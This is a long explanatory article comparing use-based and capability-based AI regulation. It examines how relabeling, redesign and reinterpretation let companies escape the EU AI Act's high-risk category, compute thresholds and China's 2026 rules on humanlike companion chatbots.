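# Regulating AI by use or by capability, and how far relabeling defeats each

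## How a law decides which AI products it covers

Governments have been writing laws specifically for artificial intelligence since about 2021, when the European Commission proposed what became the EU's AI Act. China and a number of US states have adopted rules of their own. None of these laws covers all AI. A spam filter and a program that ranks job applicants can use much the same mathematics, and lawmakers mostly want to leave the spam filter alone. So each law needs a test, usually called a *trigger*, that decides whether its duties apply to a given product, model or company. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that nobody can comply with a law or enforce it without a workable trigger. A vague trigger also leads some companies to take on duties they don't have and others to break the law without realizing it.

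Most of the argument concerns two kinds of trigger. Under *use-based regulation*, the duties depend on what an AI product is offered or used for. Under *capability-based regulation*, they depend on what the model inside the product can do, which regulators can test directly but far more often estimate from the amount of computing used to train it. A firm that wants to avoid the duties can try to move its product out of the covered category, and how easily it can do so depends a great deal on what the trigger measures.

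The EU uses both approaches in one law. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and *general-purpose AI models* (which can do many different tasks and go into many products) by their capabilities. China regulates mainly by type of service, with separate rules for kinds such as companion chatbots. US states have passed laws of both kinds. Some cover automated decisions about people, such as in hiring, and others cover the developers of *frontier models*, the general-purpose models that take the most computing to train.

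### The model and the product

An AI *model* is the trained core of a product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training, and an architecture that determines how those numbers combine to turn an input into an output. People rarely use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a product, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5. The AI Act makes the same distinction in Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an "AI system", the Act's term for what most people would call the product.

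The line between an AI model and an AI system is easier to state than to apply. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and only 43 of an AI model, and the definitions were ambiguous and inconsistent about where one ends and the other begins. The ambiguity matters when someone has to be held responsible for a harm. In one of their cases, a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them at fault rather than the underlying model because other parts of the app had drawn the material out. In another, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. OpenAI got the service restored by adding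 disclosures, which changed the product but did not remove whatever the model had already learned from that data.

One AI model can be part of thousands of products. A law based on use applies to each product separately, so rewriting one product's description affects only that product's coverage. A law based on training applies to the model, so renaming the products doesn't affect whether the model is covered.

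The AI Act also distinguishes companies by role. Under Article 3, a *provider* develops a system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name, whether for money or free. A *deployer* uses the system in its own work. A software firm that sells a program for ranking CVs is a provider, and a supermarket chain that sorts its applicants with the program is a deployer. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a supermarket that used a general chatbot to rank applicants could take on a provider's duties itself, because it would have changed the system's purpose.

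### Triggers based on purpose or use

Under nearly all of these laws, the company classifies its own product, and an authority may check the classification afterwards. The evidence the authority has to examine varies a lot depending on the criterion that triggers coverage.

Under a *declared purpose* test, coverage depends on what the provider says the product is for. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses works this way. Before the product goes on sale, the provider decides whether its intended purpose is on the list, and Article 3 bases that purpose on the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documents. A market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices products) can later check these documents for contradictions, such as terms of service that rule out hiring and an advertisement that shows a recruiter using the product. On the Commission's draft reading,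 the disclaimer alone would not keep that product out of the high-risk category. If a provider has claimed an exception from the category, Article 80 lets the authority re-examine the claim and order corrections. The provider faces fines if it classified the product as not high-risk to get around the rules.

All of that evidence concerns what the provider wrote. If a customer quietly uses the product for something else, the Act calls this "misuse", which by definition falls outside the intended purpose.

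A *type of service* trigger depends on which listed kind of service a product belongs to. Again, the company normally decides this around the time of launch. Checking is simpler in one respect, because an official can open the app and see what it does. Products that do several things are harder to classify. For example, a homework helper that chats like a friend could plausibly count as a tutor or a companion.

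Other laws classify a product by its *actual use*, meaning what the person or business running the software does with it. The deployer often has to do the classifying, and redo it for each new use. An authority can check records of past decisions and follow up complaints from the people affected. This evidence is closer to the harm than a product brochure is, but the work is spread over a huge number of businesses, many of which know little about the software. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) illustrates the problem with HB 1709, a Texas bill that never became law. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that makes decisions with a "material impact" on access to things like jobs, loans or insurance. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm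 decides who sees the advertisement. A sensible judge might well have rejected that reading, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, but the employer would have had to classify itself long before a judge was involved.

### Triggers based on the model or the company

A *floating-point operation*, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for very large and very small values. *Training compute* is the total number of these steps that went into making a model. In the EU's version, the total that counts toward the heaviest duties takes in the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The operations that a finished model spends each time it answers a question are *inference compute*, and they don't count. (Chip makers quote FLOP per *second*, which is a speed. Training compute is a total, so it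 relates to chip speed as distance relates to miles per hour.)

There are two common ways to estimate it, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for each. One starts from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by their peak speed, and by the fraction of that speed they achieved on average. An image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, on chips with a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second running at half their capacity, comes out at about 10^23 FLOP. The other starts from the model. For most large language models,

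C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of *tokens*, the word fragments in the training text. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The thresholds for frontier models sit far above that, at 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in US state laws, or roughly 130 and 1,300 times as much.

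A compute threshold is attractive because a company can work out whether it applies before training anything. Developers have to book their computing in advance, so they know approximately how much they'll use. Under the EU guidelines, a provider makes the estimate before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring the total as it grows. The Commission can later demand information and evaluate the model itself, and since August 2026 it can impose fines. It still depends heavily on the company's records, because anyone with a finished model's file can find the number of parameters but not the number of tokens used in training.

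*Legal Considerations* treats training compute as easy to measure and verify, while Ball and Ramakrishnan expect endless trouble over what to count, such as whether repeated work counts twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or whether to include a training technique that failed to improve the model. They also expect companies to game the answers to stay just below a threshold. Each view seems right for some models. A model a hundred times below the threshold doesn't need a careful count, but for a model close to it, the counting rules decide which side it falls on. The EU accepts an estimate within 30 percent, so a company that reports 0.9 × 10^25 operations in good faith might have used almost 1.2 × 10^25.

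A law can also use *test results* and cover any model that performs above some level. This is closer to what lawmakers care about, and it stays relevant as developers learn to get more out of less computing. But capabilities can generally be measured only after training, which is late if the aim is to govern the training. Good tests for general-purpose models are also hard to build. The developer will usually have the first results, and an authority with access to the model can repeat the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the more awkward problem that a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings its model under the law.

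They prefer *entity-based regulation*, in which coverage depends on a feature of the company, such as whether it spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. The company determines this once a year from its accounts, which an auditor can check.

### Ways out of a category

A company that wants to escape a trigger has three broad options, all of them much older than AI.

*Relabeling* means changing a product's name, description or declared category without materially changing what it does. For example, a landlord might title an ordinary lease a "guest agreement", hoping to avoid tenant protection laws, while the tenant pays the same rent for the same rooms.

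*Redesign below the line* means changing the product itself just enough that the law doesn't cover it. If drivers need a truck licence above a certain weight, some manufacturer will build a van that weighs a few kilos less.

In *reinterpretation*, a company reads the rule as not covering its product, without changing the product or its name. In 2010 the US Department of Energy, which sets efficiency standards for "small electric motors", defined the term to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was too powerful to be "small". The manufacturers lost in 2011 because courts then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court has since abandoned that doctrine. *Legal Considerations* cites the case to warn that an agency that defines "frontier model" without explicit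 permission from the legislature would now have a harder time defending its definition in court.

A firm that takes its product out of a regulated category is sometimes doing what lawmakers intended. Suppose the firm with the CV-ranking program stops offering it for hiring and removes the features that served recruiters, and its customers stop ranking applicants with it. Lawmakers attached duties to hiring software because bad rankings harm applicants, and the program no longer ranks applicants, so the firm has complied even if it acted purely to save money. It would be relabeling if the firm only renamed the program "talent insights" and recruiters went on rejecting people with it.

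Redesign is harder to judge because the product has changed. Whether the change amounts to evasion depends on how closely the law's trigger tracks the risk. Training compute tracks it indirectly, as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. A developer that stays under the compute threshold by building a weaker model has done roughly what the legislature hoped for. But if the model can still do everything its larger rivals can, the developer has avoided the law's duties without reducing the danger.

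## The EU's high-risk category and the purpose a provider declares

The EU's AI Act has two routes into its high-risk category. Under Article 6(1), the system is a regulated product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety check. Under Article 6(2), the system's intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III. Hiring software falls under Annex III, where classification depends heavily on how the provider describes the system's purpose, so a firm might try to avoid the high-risk category by renaming its CV-ranking program "talent insights".

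### Intended purpose and the list of uses

The provider sets the intended purpose before the product goes on sale, so classification doesn't depend on whether anybody has used the system that way yet. The definition in Article 3 covers the "specific context and conditions of use" as well as the function, so a provider can narrow its product's purpose by stating who should use it and for what. But in its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission also asks providers to describe what the system does and to leave no ambiguity about its scope. A new name therefore achieves little by itself. A provider that renames its product "talent insights" is still describing a hiring tool if its brochure shows recruiters a ranked list of applicants.

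Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Only the specific uses listed under each area count as high-risk, and the European Commission treats the list as complete until it formally amends it. Under employment, Annex III lists recruitment and selection, including targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. It also lists decisions about existing workers, such as promotion, dismissal and monitoring.

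Because the list is so specific, small differences in how a provider describes a system's use can decide whether it is high-risk. Software that uses people's profiles to choose who sees an advertisement for a vacancy is high-risk. On the Commission's reading, software that chooses the audience for a non-discriminatory advertisement about the company's pleasant workplace culture is not, as long as the advertisement isn't tied to a vacancy. On that reading, a company with many openings could run the second kind of advertisement all year without its software being high-risk.

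Annex III covers credit scoring of "natural persons", meaning human beings as opposed to companies, and the European Commission counts sole traders as natural persons. Yet in one of the Commission's examples, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated small business falls outside the category if it uses only business data. The owner and the business are legally the same person, so a bank that refuses the business a loan is refusing the owner. A vendor could go far toward avoiding the high-risk category by selling its product as a business-credit tool.

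### The exemption for minor tasks

A system with a listed use can still leave the category. Article 6(3) exempts it if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment. An example is a check for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.
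- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as finding the relevant legal provisions for an official who is about to decide a benefits claim.

The European Commission applies no further test of how risky the system is, but it reads the conditions for exemption narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. In most of its examples, the exemption depends on whether the output amounts to a judgment on the case. A system that files the papers in a visa application into fixed folders for identity documents and travel plans can be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it marks some of them as "less useful", because that judgment is part of the official's job.

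A system that performs *profiling* cannot be exempted under any of the four conditions. The AI Act borrows the term from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring patterns, which could be exempt under the third condition, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. An audit tool that works only on anonymized records keeps its exemption.

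The profiling rule probably keeps much hiring software in the high-risk category, since it is hard to see how a program could rank applicants by suitability without using personal data to evaluate how each would perform. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change this. Under some US rules, a person's part in the decision can take a tool out of coverage, but in the EU human involvement is relevant only as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system merely improves finished work. *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing from the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, says many organizations had hoped to use the exemption and concludes that the draft offers them limited relief. That seems right for tools that score people. The Commission is more generous to tools that don't, and the provider's description matters most for those.

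### One CV tool under different descriptions

Suppose a program reads CVs, extracts each person's skills and employment history, stores the results, and can match people to vacancies. Its provider could describe it in at least three ways, and the table gives the outcome of each description under the Commission's draft.

| What the provider says the tool does | Classification | Duties |
|---|---|---|
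| Ranks applicants for recruiters | High-risk | The full set, for the provider and the employer |
| Converts CVs to a standard format and organizes them in a searchable database | Listed use, but exempt under Article 6(3) | A written assessment and an entry in the EU database |
| Recommends vacancies to job seekers, who alone see the results | Outside Annex III | No high-risk duties, no assessment, no entry |

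The provider of a high-risk hiring tool must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, check its training data for bias, write detailed technical documentation, make the tool keep logs, design it so that a person can oversee it, and test its accuracy and security. The provider also needs a quality-management system. Before the first sale, it assesses the tool's conformity itself, since hiring tools don't need an outside assessor, then signs a declaration and registers the tool. After that, it must monitor the tool and report serious incidents. Employers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs, and tell applicants that it is being used on them.

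Under the second description, almost none of this applies. The provider writes down the intended purpose, why the use is on the list, which of the four conditions applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. It registers the product and keeps the assessment in case an authority asks for it. The employer has no high-risk duties.

The second description is relabeling if the program can still match people to vacancies, and in that case the provider's engineering documents will contradict its brochure. However, the Act requires providers to draw up technical documentation only for high-risk systems, so a provider that calls its tool a formatter doesn't have to prepare the evidence most likely to expose the relabeling.

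Exempt and high-risk systems can be hard to tell apart even when the provider is honest. The European Commission lists as exempt a system that organizes the information in CVs into a database for recruiters to search. It lists as high-risk a sourcing tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, searches CV databases and other sites, and returns a shortlist of matching people. A recruiter who types "Java, five years" into the exempt database is using it in a very similar way to the sourcing tool. Search software also commonly orders its results by relevance, which looks a lot like ranking when the results are applicants.

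The draft also justifies the exemption for the CV database as a "narrow procedural" task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The Commission should correct this slip, because the provider has to state which condition it relies on.

A feature update can also change whether a product is high-risk, even if its sales page stays almost the same. The European Commission exempts a program that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has supplied. If the program comes up with the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because they affect who has a chance of getting the job.

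A provider might also try to split the program, selling the CV reader and the scoring engine as separate modules and claiming the exemption for the reader. The Commission would classify components that together shape a decision about an individual as one system, including chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. Only "genuinely separable" parts can keep an exemption, and only if they don't structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. This closes the loophole but leaves independent vendors of CV readers in a difficult position, because a CV reader is meant to structure information for later assessment, and the vendor may not know which customers have connected it to a scoring engine.

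### How often the answer is unclear

In 2023 appliedAI, a German organization that helps companies adopt AI, published a classification of 106 AI systems used in businesses. It put 18 percent in the high-risk category and 42 percent outside it, and could not classify the remaining 40 percent. The unclear cases included systems in employment and critical infrastructure. The reviewers used drafts of the Act, written before lawmakers had settled the four conditions of Article 6(3), so the figures don't describe the law as it stands. They do suggest that the drafts left a lot of room for interpretation. A provider in the unclear 40 percent could have adopted the reading that suited it without relabeling or redesigning its system.

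The European Commission's draft should shrink the unclear group, at least in hiring. It lists twenty worked examples for recruitment alone, of which nine are high-risk, six fall outside Annex III and five are exempt. The Commission chose them to illustrate the rules, so the proportions don't show what share of recruitment systems on the market falls into each category.

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so a provider is free to disagree with them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reasonably argues that national authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it needs well-argued documentation. According to the same article, the Commission plans to adopt the final version of the guidelines by the end of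 2026.

### Chatbots that can do almost anything

A general-purpose chatbot can rank CVs, mark exams and assess loan applications, although nobody built it for these tasks. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organizations regularly ask whether this makes tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot automatically high-risk.

For the European Commission, whether a chatbot is high-risk depends on how its provider presents it. If the provider offers it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses, which makes it high-risk. The Commission would apply this particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. To avoid the high-risk category, the provider has to exclude those uses clearly and concretely in every document, from the usage policy to the sales material.

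Treating a provider's silence about hiring as specifying hiring is a demanding reading of Article 3, and a provider might challenge it in court. The article defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified, and a provider that never mentions hiring has arguably not specified it. But a company that advertises an assistant for all office work has used a description that could include hiring. Silence is therefore risky, while a consistent prohibition is fairly safe, so chatbot providers have good reason to forbid high-risk uses whether or not they expect customers to obey.

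When a customer disobeys the provider, as the supermarket does when it ranks applicants with a general chatbot, Article 25 moves the provider's duties to that customer. A company also takes on these duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name or trademark on one already on the market. A reseller that rebrands a CV ranker therefore takes on the provider's duties unless a contract allocates them differently.

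The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it still has to help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package of amendments also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, defines this help to include sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Under the amendments, a provider that refuses to help can also be fined. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

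So the same prohibition in the chatbot's terms helps keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category and frees its provider from helping the supermarket. The supermarket must then document and test a system built on a model that it didn't train and can't inspect. A careful supermarket would stop ranking applicants with the chatbot, but a careless one may never learn that it has become a provider.

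Supervision is divided in the same way. Under the amended Article 75, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts. The Office would therefore decide whether OpenAI had really excluded hiring from ChatGPT's purpose, while the supermarket's national authority would supervise the supermarket.

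European Parliament and Council negotiators took a different approach to "nudification" apps, which produce fake intimate images of real people, and banned them in the same package. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended to make such images without consent. Unless the provider has adequate safeguards, it also covers systems whose design or capabilities make the images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", so calling an app a photo editor does not exempt it.

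The amended rules for safety components have a similar safeguard. A component fulfils a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A component whose failure would endanger people also counts, whatever the provider intended.

Annex III has no such backstop. Almost any capable chatbot can foreseeably be used to rank CVs, so adding a test based on foreseeable use would cover nearly all of them unless their providers blocked the task. Blocking it reliably would probably also stop people from getting help with their own applications. There is a reasonable argument for regulating CV ranking by purpose, because a ranked list is harmful only when certain people use it, whereas a fake nude image is harmful whenever the person depicted hasn't consented.

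### Reclassification and fines

Under Article 80, an authority that re-examines a claimed exemption tests the system against the four conditions. If it finds the system high-risk, it sets the provider a deadline for meeting all the high-risk requirements. A provider that misses the deadline faces fines, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market. A provider that deliberately misclassified its system can be penalized even if it meets the deadline.

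A provider that wrongly claims an exemption gets time to comply if the mistake was honest, and one with a plausible written assessment can usually present its error that way. To show deliberate evasion, the authority would need evidence of intent, such as internal emails or a sales pitch that contradicts the provider's documentation. Claiming a doubtful exemption therefore carries little risk for a provider that keeps its paperwork consistent.

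Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's duties. The maximum for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1 percent. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and in 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended that rule to companies that have slightly outgrown the small-business definition. A hiring software vendor with a turnover of €40 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €1.2 million for breaching its provider duties.

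Article 80 is written for providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption. A provider that describes its product so that it never matches a listed use doesn't need the exemption, so it leaves no assessment or database entry, as a provider claiming the exemption would. An authority that suspects it has to fall back on its general powers over products on the market. A company that wants to avoid attention therefore does better to deny that its product is for hiring than to claim the exemption, though it then has to give up marketing the product to recruiters.

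The registration entry for exempt systems also now contains less information. In its original proposal for the amendments, the Commission wanted to abolish registration for these systems. The European Parliament and Council kept it because they considered it still crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But they deleted the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk, and the list of countries where the product is on sale. The entry still shows the system's purpose and the condition the provider relies on, and an authority can still request the full assessment. A journalist or a rejected applicant can look up a provider's claim that its CV tool does only a "preparatory task" but can no longer read the provider's reasons there.

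### The delay to December 2027

None of this has been tested in a real case yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products and their safety components to 2 August 2028. The postponement covers Article 6, the duties that follow from it, and Article 25. Until the rules apply, a provider has no high-risk classification to dispute, an authority has nothing to reclassify under Article 80, and the supermarket can rank applicants with its chatbot without becoming a provider under the Act.

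The Commission's own lateness was part of the cause. It missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for the classification guidelines, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. More than 110 EU-based businesses, among others, lobbied for a two-year pause. The technical standards that would tell providers how to comply were also late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

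The delay also lets some providers avoid the high-risk duties without relabeling their systems. Under the amended Article 111, if a system is on the market before the rules start to apply, they cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A vendor that launches a CV ranker in November 2027 can therefore openly sell it as a CV ranker for years, to new and existing customers, with no high-risk duties. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless.

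In return, the vendor can't substantially redesign the product. This restriction may not matter for a scoring program that runs on a fixed formula, but it could be serious for a product built on a large language model, where customers expect regular upgrades. How serious will depend on which changes authorities accept as minor.

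## China's rules by type of service

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has issued most of China's rules on AI services, often with other agencies. The rules overlap, so a product outside one set usually still falls under others.

### Filing a model and registering a product

The first of these rules took effect in March 2022 and covers recommendation algorithms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of China's AI rules, lists the software involved, including programs that select videos for a feed, rank search results, recommend goods in an online shop or generate content. If such a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must file the algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch, so the service is already running when the regulator is notified.

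In January 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) added rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated text, voices, music, images and virtual people. The rules, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), apply to internet information services that use this technology in China. The service provider, which offers a product to users, and the technical supporter, which supplies the technology, may both have to file for the same product. One company can have both roles. Baidu, for example, filed separately for its ERNIE model as a service provider and as a technical supporter. Baidu would therefore still have had to file if it had described ERNIE only as technology it supplies.

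The measures on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), followed in August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. In practice, filing for these services works much like licensing, because officials examine the model before the public can use it. By December 24, 2025, 139 large models had completed the process in Shanghai alone, according to China Daily's *Shanghai rising as leader in AI integration* (2026).

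The same measures exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A bank can give its staff a chatbot without filing anything under the measures, but they apply once it opens the same chatbot to customers. A maker of office software can easily use this exclusion, but a consumer app would have to stop serving the public.

If a company's product only calls another company's filed model, sending it users' questions and displaying the answers, the company registers the product with the local cyberspace office and doesn't file a model of its own. This makes sense, since officials have already examined the model. But a company that has retrained a filed model on its own data has arguably made a new one, and the rule gives it a reason to report that it only calls the original, since that avoids a full filing.

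None of these rules depends on training compute, the usual test for frontier models in the EU and US states. A draft AI law published by Chinese legal scholars in 2024 would have used computing power as one of the criteria for placing a model in a class of "critical" AI, which would be supervised more closely. The government was under no obligation to take up this academic proposal. In a January law-firm commentary, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, 贾 and 龙 (2026) noted that China still had no statute devoted to AI, so regulators had to base new rules on laws about other subjects. The CAC did so again that April, when it issued rules on humanlike chatbots under laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Those rules measure a service's size by its number of users.

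### The test of sustained emotional interaction

The April rules, called the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, have been in force since July 15, 2026. The CAC issued them with four other agencies. Under Article 2, as translated in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese version by a law firm, a service is covered if it meets three conditions:

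- It uses AI to offer something to the public in mainland China.
- It simulates a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication.
- It provides sustained emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support.

Article 2 then excludes customer service, question answering from a knowledge base, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only where they don't involve sustained emotional interaction. This condition makes it hard for a maker to avoid the Measures by relabeling an app without changing what it does. An app that teaches English conversation by correcting grammar and answering questions is an education service, and the Measures don't apply to it. If the teacher is a character who remembers the student's bad week, asks about it every evening and offers comfort, the Measures probably cover the app, even if its maker calls it a language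 course.

The EU's list of high-risk uses has no such condition, so an EU provider can go far toward leaving the high-risk category by describing a narrower purpose. In China, a provider that describes its companion service as a tutor still has to meet a condition on what the tutor does.

The test is vague, however. The Measures don't say how many days, messages or hours make interaction "sustained", and they don't define "emotional". Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* notes that the rule leaves much of this to providers. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, want clearer concepts and propose a general definition combined with a list of examples. They would also separate the duties of direct and indirect providers, which matters when one company supplies the model and another supplies the character.

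A provider in this category may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and it needs a parent's consent to offer any other humanlike service to a child under 14. It must build a mode for minors with time limits and parental controls. It must also send users of any age a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user appears to be in danger of suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The provider may not make replacing social contact or encouraging dependence a goal of the service. Companion-chatbot laws in US states, by contrast, concentrate on suicide, minors and disclosure.

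The provider must also assess the safety of its service and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office. Article 22 requires this when the provider launches a humanlike service or adds humanlike functions to an existing one, when new technology significantly changes the service, when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and when there are risks to national security or the public interest.

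A company would gain little by splitting one app into several small ones to stay under the user thresholds, because every launch requires an assessment anyway. The thresholds probably matter most for companion apps that were already running in July 2026 and for small ones that grow. Article 22 doesn't specify whether the count covers a whole app or only its companion feature, and the difference could be large for a general assistant with a small companion section.

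If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces an order to stop the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts that maximum at about $30,000. This is far below the fines the AI Act allows, so a large company has more to fear from losing the service.

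Providers may have a better chance of avoiding the Measures by changing their audience or moving abroad than by renaming their service. Like the 2023 measures, they apply only to services for the public. Latham & Watkins thinks they probably don't cover internal use, in which case an employer could give its staff an emotional-support chatbot without following them. Lawyers disagree about whether the Measures apply to foreign providers. Latham & Watkins considers it unlikely, since the text doesn't address the point. 贾 and 龙, writing about the draft, thought its phrase about serving the public in China could include a service supplied from outside the country, and the final text keeps nearly the same phrase.

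### How the scope narrowed

The Cyberspace Administration of China's first version was much broader. *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), published on December 27, covered products and services that simulated human traits and engaged in emotional interaction. It didn't require the interaction to be sustained, and it listed no excluded services. On a literal reading, it might have covered a customer-service bot that apologized warmly to an angry customer.

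The draft's scope was unclear to readers at the time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, wrote that it might cover only companions or virtually all chatbots, and that its scope would largely determine how burdensome the rules became. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, described the category as including personalized virtual assistants and interactive chatbots. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* found it ambiguous whether the draft covered general-purpose chatbots. Its author thought coverage of a spoken-language tutor would depend on the purpose of the interaction, the design intent and the depth of the relationship with the user.

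The April text settled part of this by adding the word "sustained" and the list of exclusions. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) similarly reported that the CAC's rule covers services that provide "continuous emotional interaction". The agencies also dropped at least one ban. According to Geopolitechs, the draft prohibited services that simulate an elderly user's relatives. The final Article 15 only requires guidance, warnings and help for elderly users, and Article 6 encourages companionship services for them.

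The change removed a serious legal risk for ordinary work assistants without requiring companies to relabel or redesign them. It also created new exclusions that companies offering companions could try to claim. The draft had no exclusion for education, so a company gained nothing by calling its companion a tutor. Under the final text, doing so helps the company if officials accept the description without checking it.

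### What the companies withdrew

China's biggest consumer AI companies chose to close their companion features rather than relabel them. Tencent removed the companion feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on June 30, 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba told users in early July that similar features in Doubao and Qwen would close by July 15. In March 2026, Doubao had about 345 million monthly active users and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security.

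The features let people turn a general chatbot into a named character with a fixed personality. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported that the characters included assistants and tutors as well as companions. Alibaba said in its notice that it would stop "humanlike interactive agents and user-created agent functions" on July 10, five days before its other agent services. ByteDance attributed the closure of its feature to "product function adjustments", which does not make clear whether it thought the Measures covered its characters.

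Some English headlines reported that the companies were shutting down their "AI agents", a term that normally means software that carries out tasks on its own, such as booking a trip. The companies kept those agents and removed their chatbot characters. In *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*, Maynard traces the confusion to the Chinese word 智能体, which product teams use for both.

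ByteDance and Alibaba still removed more than the Measures required. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), people also used these characters for language learning and scenario-based writing. The Measures exclude language tutors without sustained emotional interaction, so the companies could have kept those. But removing the whole feature was much simpler than sorting the characters, because users wrote them and a platform can't easily tell which are tutors, which are lovers, and which started as tutors and became something else.

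Compliance may not have been the only motive. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, quote the internet analyst Liu Dingding, who thought the companies might also be cutting investment in a business with little commercial promise. Such cuts could explain why the companies didn't try harder to save the feature, but not why three competitors closed it within about two weeks of one another, just as the Measures took effect.

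ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes users who lost their AI companions, including a 24-year-old woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. The Measures don't prohibit companions for adults like her, so ByteDance could lawfully have kept the boyfriend running if it had accepted the duties they impose on companion services.

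### Companions under other names

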